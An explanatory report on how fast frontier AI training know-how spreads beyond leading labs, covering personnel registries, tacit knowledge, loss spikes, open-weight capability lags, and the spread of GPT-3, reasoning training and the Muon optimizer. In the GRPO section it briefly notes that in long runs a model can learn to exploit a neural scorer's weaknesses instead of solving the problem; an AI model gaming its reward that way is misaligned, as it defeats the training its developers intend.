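# How fast frontier AI training know-how spreads beyond the leading labs

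## Training know-how and the idea of listing the people who have it

A frontier AI model is a neural network whose abilities are at or near the best in the world at the time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build such models. These leading labs need chips, data and a lot of money. They also need training know-how, meaning the methods, settings, engineering practice and judgement that turn chips and data into a working model. Know-how is harder to hold on to than chips because labs publish papers, engineers change employers, and rivals study the finished models.

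How fast this know-how spreads matters to anyone who wants to control who builds frontier AI. Governments might confine frontier development to approved projects and enforce the limit by tracking researchers as well as chips, as one draft treaty proposes. The obvious tool for tracking researchers is a personnel registry, an official list of people with frontier training experience and where they work. The rationale is that a secret project needs someone who can run the training, and if few people can, those few are worth watching. But the list is useful only while the knowledge stays with the people on it. If a competent engineer can learn the same skills from papers and public code within a year, the list will soon miss most of the people who have them. It will stay useful for much longer if the skills pass only from one practitioner to another.

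### What goes into a frontier model

A developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the network's adjustable numbers and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the institute's largest model, which has about 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them on any one token. Its main training stage covered 15.1 trillion tokens and so took 6 × 23 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴, operations.

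Much of the work on data goes into making it. About 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, meaning that the institute generated the text instead of collecting it. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of how a newly formed team trained a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch in three months, lists six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages between them. Algorithms cover the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Skilled people choose among all these options, notice when something has gone wrong and find out why. Two teams with the same compute can end up with models of very different ability, and know-how accounts for a good part of the difference.

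Training happens in stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the compute, the network learns to predict the next token in text such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Few teams can afford to do this twice at full size, so they make the main choices beforehand by testing small models and extrapolating from the results. After pre-training, the institute ran a shorter middle stage on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with increasingly long documents.

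Post-training, the last stage, shapes how the model behaves. In part of it, the model learns to imitate good examples. In another part, called reasoning training, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning, a checker scores the outcome, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Checking is easy for a sum, or for a program that comes with tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a version of this training for tasks without a clear right answer, in which the model itself grades attempts against written criteria. All of post-training took 13.3 days for the largest K2-Horizon model.

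### Four things that can spread

The news that something works can spread without the know-how behind it, and it helps rivals because they learn that it is worth persisting. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) quotes a physicist on the patience it takes to get a helium–neon laser started: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Similarly, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but were held up by not knowing how useful it would be.

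A written method, whether a paper, a technical report or a body of code, carries more than the news. A finished model is different again. It is a file of parameters, and whoever holds the file can run the model with no idea of how to make another. (If anyone may download the file, it is an open-weight model.)

That leaves tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and cannot fully write down. Harry Collins, the sociologist who recorded the physicist's remark, uses the term more broadly, for anything scientists pass on through personal contact but have not written down. An expert may be hiding a trick, may not realise that a visitor needs to be told something, or may not know that one of their own habits matters.

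Collins had shown a quarter of a century earlier that a written method may not be enough to pass on a working skill. In early 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory ran the first TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The laboratory kept it secret for two years before announcing it in early 1970, and a journal article followed that June. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed the scientists at each. The laser cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or through a transfer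 of staff. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device.

Secrecy was part of the trouble. One scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But often the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A group that tried to follow the equations found this impossible. Yet a British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

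Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins thought the field unusually well suited to making his point. He also mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, so written instructions can eventually convey more of what first had to be learned from other people. The comparison with AI is also loose in an important respect, because much of a training method is code, which can be copied exactly. The study supports a registry in that only people who had built a laser could pass the skill on, and a list of practitioners would tell a government most in that situation. But only four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved anyone going to work at another laboratory for a long period. The rest happened through visits and phone calls, which a record of who works where would miss.

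A lack of skill can hold up a field for a long time. A Moscow group measured how slowly the ringing of a sapphire crystal dies away, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory matched its figures. A Glasgow team matched them in June 1999, after exchange visits in which it learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread and keep making tiny adjustments for days. One of its members then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins says tacit knowledge only partly explains the delay, since the Cold War had kept the groups apart and left some Western physicists doubting the result. A visit wasn't strictly necessary either, since an Australian group said in July 1999 that it had reproduced the result independently.

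### A jump in the training loss

Handling loss spikes is a good example of such skill in AI. The training loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token. It should fall smoothly, but it occasionally jumps. Engineers save the network's state at regular intervals, in checkpoints, so that they can go back and try again.

The K2-Horizon engineers automated the first response. Every 30 minutes a monitor reads the recent loss values, and if ten steps in a row exceed 0.97 and the largest exceeds 1.2, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint before those steps. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's training, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, but the loss jumped again at almost the same place on five of the six attempts that got that far. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point. New spikes then appeared a little later,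 and the monitor restarted training from step 200,500 more than forty times before a restart from step 200,000 got past them.

Most of this is easy to write down. The institute has published the thresholds, the spacing of the checkpoints and the training code. It deliberately leaves an engineer to decide how far to go back when the same failure keeps recurring. Even the thresholds need some judgement, because they fit that run's loss values and someone must reset them if the range shifts. Collins suggested in 2001 that scientists should report how many attempts a result took, so that imitators would know how long to keep trying. *K2-Horizon* does roughly that by recording 40 occasions when the run went back beyond the latest checkpoint, the furthest by 4,217 steps.

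Choosing the right response depends on guessing the cause, and the same symptom can have several. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to abnormal passages in the data, such as a single token repeated throughout. At DeepSeek, the spikes came back even after returning to an earlier point in training. Its engineers linked them to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. They found two remedies: capping the values, and choosing the sub-networks with a slightly older copy of the parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* describes both, so a rival can copy them, although the paper leaves open why they work.

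Engineers have long treated spikes by rules of thumb, such as going back to an earlier point in training, skipping the nearby data, or changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), but researchers sometimes find the cause later. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reproduced spikes in small models and traced one slow, fatal kind to rounding error in the network's last layer. Computing that layer at higher precision prevented the failure, as did using a different adjustment procedure for that layer alone. Any team can now apply these fixes, although the largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model. Better monitoring tools also help. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows a single isolated spike in an entire run, which its developers credit to detailed tracking of the network's internal signals.

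Other faults raise no alarm. Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, restarted the training of a 3-billion-parameter model after a trillion tokens because it was doing worse than expected. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the cause was that processors that should have had different random seeds all had the same one. Although the bug can be described in a line, it takes experience to suspect it. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company complains that published reports leave such episodes out, and it calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline". It also estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. If that is right, a registry that misses a few people may have missed a whole team.

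Training experience can also be stored in written records. The new team in *No Second Run* kept a shared record of measurements, code changes and failed ideas, and used AI agents to search it for the causes of faults. One search covered more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings. The team resolved five faults in about a month, and estimated that such work can take months without the record. People still decided which data problems to pursue first and approved the repairs. The time saved is the team's impression, since nobody repeated the project without the agents. But such a record can pass to another organisation without anyone changing employer, and a list of people with training experience would not show the transfer.

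### Lag in capability and lag in method

Lag is the time between a leading lab first reaching a level of capability or using a method and another developer, the follower lab, doing the same. Lag in capability is how long the follower takes to have a model that performs as well, while lag in method is how long it takes to do the same thing in the same way. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind had a better model within seven months of OpenAI publishing GPT-3, but the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, by Meta, took 23 months.

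A lab may also master a method within weeks but lack the chips to reach the capability, or match the capability in its own way without ever learning the method. Lag in method is more directly relevant to a registry, which lists people with know-how. Lag in capability is much easier to observe, because outsiders can test a model but not what an engineer knows.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. When Collins visited the British laboratories, the TEA laser had been public for about eighteen months and had been working for more than three years. AI developers also hold back results before publishing them, so a lag measured between releases is too long if the follower waited longer than the leader to publish, and too short if the leader waited longer.

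## How far behind the leading labs other developers are

Most measurements of capability lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Open-weight models are a convenient proxy for the followers because outsiders can test them freely. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by two to ten months, depending on the tests and the rule for matching models. The proxy is imperfect because some followers don't release their weights. Meta, for example, released a closed model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It scored 155.1 on an index from Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that tracks AI progress, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier.

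### Two ways to time a follower

The simpler method is to choose a score, say 50%, on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) and measure the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was released on 12 September 2024 and passed several such thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, the product of DeepSeek's own reasoning training, passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025. The lag for each of those thresholds is therefore 130 days, or 4.3 months.

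The other method combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag is the time since the best closed model of the day last scored no higher than today's best open-weight model. The Epoch Capabilities Index calculates such a score by fitting a statistical model to all the available results, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index.

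Two models rarely have the same score, because each lab releases a new one only every few weeks or months. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to estimate the lag despite this: matching the follower's model with the leading model that scored next above it, matching it with the one next below, or fitting smooth lines to both series and comparing the lines. The choice of method can change the estimated lag by months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored slightly less, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored slightly more, at 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight behind GPT-5. A straight line between those two models' scores reaches 151.6 in late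 September, which gives a lag of just under seven months.

Epoch AI deals with the problem by allowing for uncertainty in the scores. It redraws its benchmark results at random many times, so that some results drop out and others count twice, and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws. This threshold favors followers, since a model that is probably still weaker can count as having caught up. Epoch makes the comparison for every day in the period and averages the results.

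### Looking back and looking forward

Estimates differ widely on how far behind Llama 3.1 405B was when Meta released it in July 2024. Epoch's 2024 report on open models found that Llama had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. TIME reported that Ben Cottier, the report's lead researcher, put the general lag at about a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Llama's lag at 71 days. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days before Llama, on 13 May 2024.

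The two figures measure different lags. A forward-looking lag is the time from the release of a leader's model, here GPT-4, until a follower matches it. A backward-looking lag starts with the follower's model and counts back to the first leading model that performed as well. Llama was already well ahead of GPT-4 when it was released. In Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, it has 128.1, almost level with GPT-4o at 128.4, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has 122.1.

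A government deciding how long it has to prepare wants the forward-looking figure, which is how long other developers will take to match a leading model, but nobody can yet know it for the newest models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026. On 3 December it also led the index that Raschka uses, with 368 points against 337 for the best open-weight model, so no open-weight model had yet matched it there. Averaging only the lags for models that have already been matched would make recent lags look too short, because if a model is a few months old, any match so far must have been quick. Researchers usually avoid this by starting from the follower's release and looking back to the leading model it matched.

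Raschka measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another combined score. He matches each model with the first closed one at or above its score, the rule that gives Kimi K2.6 its shortest lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro, also from Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date.

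### Epoch AI's averages

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. It had earlier found a lag of about a year in 2024. Much of the drop must come from the change in Epoch's method rather than from followers catching up, because the three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period of the earlier finding.

The next estimate, from May 2026, was four months. It covers 1 January to 28 May of that year, when the gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This estimate doesn't require an open-weight model to have the higher score outright. When Epoch AI applied that stricter rule, the lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap fits the six-month figure better, because Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes 8 points equal to almost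 seven months of progress.

Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had lagged behind the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The smallest Chinese lag is longer than the average lag for open-weight models, even though Chinese companies made many of the best open-weight models. This is partly because Meta's Llama models were ahead of the Chinese ones in the early years, and a difference in matching rules may explain some of the rest.

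Newer evidence on Chinese developers comes from individual models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months and close to Epoch's average. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind at release. That is a shorter lag than Epoch estimated for any Chinese model, but Raschka's index uses a different scale and a lenient rule.

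The lag also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a September 2026 test in which models had to reason about the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs of it half-built. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### Public and private tests

GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which put it 3.4 months behind the frontier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. CAISI, using a different set of tests, estimated the model's gap to be nearly twice as long.

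One likely reason is that some benchmarks are public and others are private. A public benchmark's questions, and often its answers, are online, so they can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also run the test repeatedly during training and keep whatever raises the score. The evaluator withholds a private benchmark's questions, so a high score is better evidence that the model can handle problems it has not seen.

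In 2026, researchers who run a private benchmark applied the stopwatch method to 17 tests, nine public and eight private. They set thresholds 5 percentage points apart on most of the tests and obtained about 110 usable lags. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the closed frontier on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both sets of tests, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since. Because the two sets have no test in common, the shared trend is some evidence that the growth is real.

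The researchers suspect that developers of open-weight models leave some test questions in their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers pursue public scores more aggressively. Leading labs have less need to pursue those scores because they have more business customers, more feedback from real use, and probably more varied data. The researchers speculate that the gap is even wider on real work than on private benchmarks, since those benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers train on such tasks.

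The stopwatch method times each threshold separately, which lengthens the measured lag when a new open-weight model passes several at once, as often happens. For example, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a lag of about ten months on one threshold because no earlier open-weight model had passed it, although the model as a whole was closer to the frontier than that. This could explain some of the difference from Epoch's figure of four months, but not the difference between public and private tests, since the researchers treated both alike.

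Other weaknesses could make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. To keep test questions private, evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to store the data, and a faulty set-up at one of these companies can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and evaluators have partly exposed the ARC-AGI puzzles by sending them to closed models over the internet. If closed models gained from this, they passed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have.

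No benchmark covers every model, so Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, judged for each threshold whether an untested model would probably have reached it first. The researchers overruled some of these judgments, always to include a data point. Many of the older scores come from the models' own developers. Benchmarks also tend to cover more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. The direction of the public–private difference is more certain than its size, because Epoch reports the same pattern and there is a plausible mechanism for it.

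### Tests of hacking skill

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in offensive cybersecurity, where they want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a dangerous model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its own tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

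The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of this kind and cannot tell whether a model stopped making progress because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

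Epoch's figure is similar, at 6-7 months for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) ranked models on a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, which put it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

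By December the gap had "broadly held", according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro dates from October and its weights from November, so the lag on these new, better-defended networks is four or five months. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind.

Researchers disagree about whether followers are catching up. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and 2026, while the 17-benchmark comparison shows the overall lag growing since January 2025. yaroslavvb's chart shows the lag peaking at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then falling to between two and three and a half months. DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks after V3, marks the narrowest lag on another chart. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues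 (2026) argue against judging all models by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its era. Once most models score near the top of an old test, it can no longer show which ones lead. The direction of the trend is therefore much less certain than the existence of a gap of some months.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

All these figures measure the time between public dates, so they understate the lag if the leader held its model back for longer than the follower did. For example, if the leader waits four months to make its model public and the follower waits one, a public lag of four months corresponds to an actual lag of seven.

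Leading labs probably wait longer than other developers to release their models. Epoch AI notes that they do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate may understate the gap. According to its records, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A follower that matched o3 would have a lag almost four months longer if it were measured from the announcement rather than the release, assuming that o3 did not improve in between. Google's delay with Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. Partners had the model on 30 September 2026 and the public got it on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart.

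Labs sometimes announce a model without releasing it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by late September GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and anyone could download it. The lag from Anthropic's announcement was five months. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so would not measure a lag from a restricted model like Mythos Preview.

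Followers also hold models back. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October but didn't publish the weights until 4 November, so the release date of the weights overstates how far behind Moonshot was. But followers have less to gain from waiting, because their models lose value each time a leader releases a better one. Outsiders cannot check how long the leading labs keep models internal, so they cannot precisely work out the true lag from public release dates.

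### What a short lag can come from

Even an exact figure for the capability lag would not show how far behind other developers are in method. They have much less computing power than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the older name of Z.ai) combined. Z.ai still came within about six months of the frontier. Its engineers might know nearly everything the leaders know and waste less compute. Or they may have trained their model partly on the outputs of a leader's model, a technique called distillation, which can pass on an ability without the method that first produced it.

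Money alone does not explain why some developers are further behind than others. Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's Ergo was almost six months behind when its weights came out, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind. Amazon may lack some know-how that Moonshot has, or it may have started later or spent less on this model. To find out what followers have learned, we need to know when they began using each method.

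## How long specific training methods took to reach other labs

Between 2020 and 2025, other developers usually took between two months and two years to match a capability that a leading lab had publicly demonstrated. The range is wide mainly because some developers already had most of the method and plenty of chips, and only needed a reason to combine them. Others had to wait until someone published the details or chips became cheaper.

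### GPT-3 and its imitators

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the network's design, the training procedure and the settings, but OpenAI did not release the parameters or the training software. Rivals therefore had most of the written method from the first day, and the time they took to reproduce the model shows how much else they needed.

The first imitation of GPT-3 came about six months after the original, when researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a Chinese-language model with 2.6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* also lists much larger models from Huawei (200 billion parameters), the South Korean company Naver (204 billion) and the Israeli company AI21 Labs (178 billion).

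In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier counted nine models of GPT-3's class that came before Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. None seems to have been a deliberate copy. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has the same design as the original and scores within 2% of it. OPT-175B barely qualifies, at about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, although Meta calls it "comparable to GPT-3" in *OPT* (2022). The 23 months Meta took to replicate GPT-3 are therefore a poor guide to how long the method took to spread. Few developers had any reason to spend millions of dollars on an exact copy of an ageing model, and once Meta decided to make one, the project took only about 78 days.

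DeepMind was much faster. It finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, in December 2020, but outsiders could not have known this until it published a paper on Gopher a year later. Comparing the dates of the two papers would therefore give a lag of 19 months. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and thinks it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

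Cottier ranked compute as the main obstacle and engineering expertise as the second. Data cost little by comparison, and most of the ideas were public. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and experiments and failed attempts brought total compute spending to about $49 million. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million in all, with a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient, explain part of the drop in cost. Published insights and open-source software had also made the work technically easier.

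Money can partly make up for a lack of skill. Cottier thinks about four people with two years' combined experience training models of a billion parameters or more could have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million for compute. That budget would have allowed for some failures. With $2 million, the project would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. The number of people worth putting on a registry therefore depends on how much compute a secret project could get.

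Knowing all of GPT-3's settings saved an imitator only about 8% of the compute. The lack of suitable public code delayed Meta by only about two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months. EleutherAI had set out to replicate GPT-3 and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. The figures for savings and delays are one researcher's estimates, informed by about 30 experts, and many could be several times too high or too low.

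### OpenAI shows a reasoning model

OpenAI disclosed far less about reasoning training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1-preview on 12 September, described the method only in outline. Large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought. Two charts showed accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for talented American high-school students, rising with more of this training and with more thinking time. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and the full o1 model solved 74%. The post did not describe the algorithm, the data or how OpenAI scored answers. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

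With so little information, many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through branching lines of reasoning, much as a chess program searches through moves. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, came to doubt this. In his Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he pointed out that one could produce a similar chart from a model without any search by running it many times, grouping the answers by how much compute each had used, and averaging the scores within each group.

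DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, and reported similar scores on AIME and on MATH, another mathematics benchmark. Users could watch the model's reasoning as it appeared. A week later Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model that Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called "clearly inspired by OpenAI's work on reasoning in o1". Alibaba made the weights public but published no research paper (ETCentric, *Qwen with Questions*, 2024). Google released an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December.

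All three came out before anyone had published a full method. That changed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 on the 20th with its weights and a report on the training. The same month, *Kimi k1.5* (2025) described Moonshot's own reinforcement learning and reported 77.5% on AIME. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that researchers had until then been "staring at potentially misleading blog posts".

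Release dates may overstate how long a method took to spread. Epoch AI has heard a rumour, which it finds believable, that Anthropic replicated reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic already knew the method for most of those five months.

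The starting date is uncertain too. In November 2023, the press began reporting on a reasoning project at OpenAI, first called Q* and later Strawberry. If OpenAI had a working prototype by then, DeepSeek was about a year behind.

### How DeepSeek's method works

DeepSeek's algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each training question, the model writes several answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 16 for R1-Zero, the first version of the model. A program checks and scores each answer, and the model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score answers to reasoning tasks, because in long training runs a model can learn to exploit that network's weaknesses instead of solving the problem.

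The scores only matter relative to the other answers in the group. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model writes four answers and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. The squares of these differences average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of about −0.58.

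The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the gain from changing an answer's probability in a single update, and it penalizes drifting far from a recent copy of the model. DeepSeek updated that copy every 400 steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.87, but if half are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 1. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

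R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps of this training, with 32 questions in each. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer even though DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of long reasoning. But the chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of readable examples and added further stages.

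DeepSeek had published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024 in DeepSeekMath, a paper on mathematical reasoning, so it had people who had used the algorithm seven months before OpenAI announced o1-preview. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs how the company got from there to R1. In DeepSeekMath, it had applied GRPO to a model that had already learned from worked mathematics. For R1-Zero, it dropped that step, started from a much stronger pre-trained model, and relied on rewards alone.

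David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but he gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, and OpenAI had in any case hidden o1's raw chains of thought. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face could not completely rule out copying, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that replications by other labs had convinced him that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without it.

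### Small teams reproduce the result

Universities followed within days of R1. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (February 2025) lists two academic efforts alongside those of companies. In one, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle for less than $30 in computing costs, and it learned to check its own attempts. This shows that the basic effect is cheap to reproduce, though a model that is good at one puzzle is far less capable than o1.

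*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek had not released its training data or all its settings. Larger projects had to fill these gaps themselves. The missing data included 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had used to train smaller models to imitate R1. Several groups made their own examples by giving R1 questions and keeping the answers that passed a check. One of these projects, Light-R1, scored 73.0% on AIME with fewer than 80,000 examples, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's model of the same size. But Light-R1 had the finished R1 to imitate, so its score is not evidence that its developers could have produced R1's reasoning through reinforcement learning.

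Reproducing the reinforcement learning took longer. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter model and scored only 30% on AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 47% with a model of the same size. By March 2025 the team had found changes that raised the score to 50%, and it published them with its code under the name DAPO. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some of the changes, which include loosening the limit on each update and discarding questions that the model never answers correctly. Another variant from that spring, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three algorithms as different ways of handling that standard deviation.

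About two months after R1, outsiders had made up for the details that DeepSeek withheld. It helped that they generally started from open-weight models that someone else had pre-trained, often Alibaba, so only the last stage of training spread this quickly.

### Muon, a method from outside the large labs

Muon spread the other way, from independent researchers to companies. It is an optimizer, the procedure that determines how to change the parameters after each batch of data. The usual choice, AdamW, scales the change separately for each parameter, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It first averages recent changes into a momentum matrix M, which can be written as M = UΣVᵀ. U and V describe a set of directions, and Σ contains the strength of the change in each. Muon then replaces M with UVᵀ, as *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026)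 explains, so that every direction gets the same strength and a few strong ones no longer dominate. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a short series of matrix multiplications called the Newton–Schulz iteration.

Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The code was open to everyone. *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* (2026) lists nine people as authors of the contest's code, two of them only by username, which would have made it hard for a government to register them.

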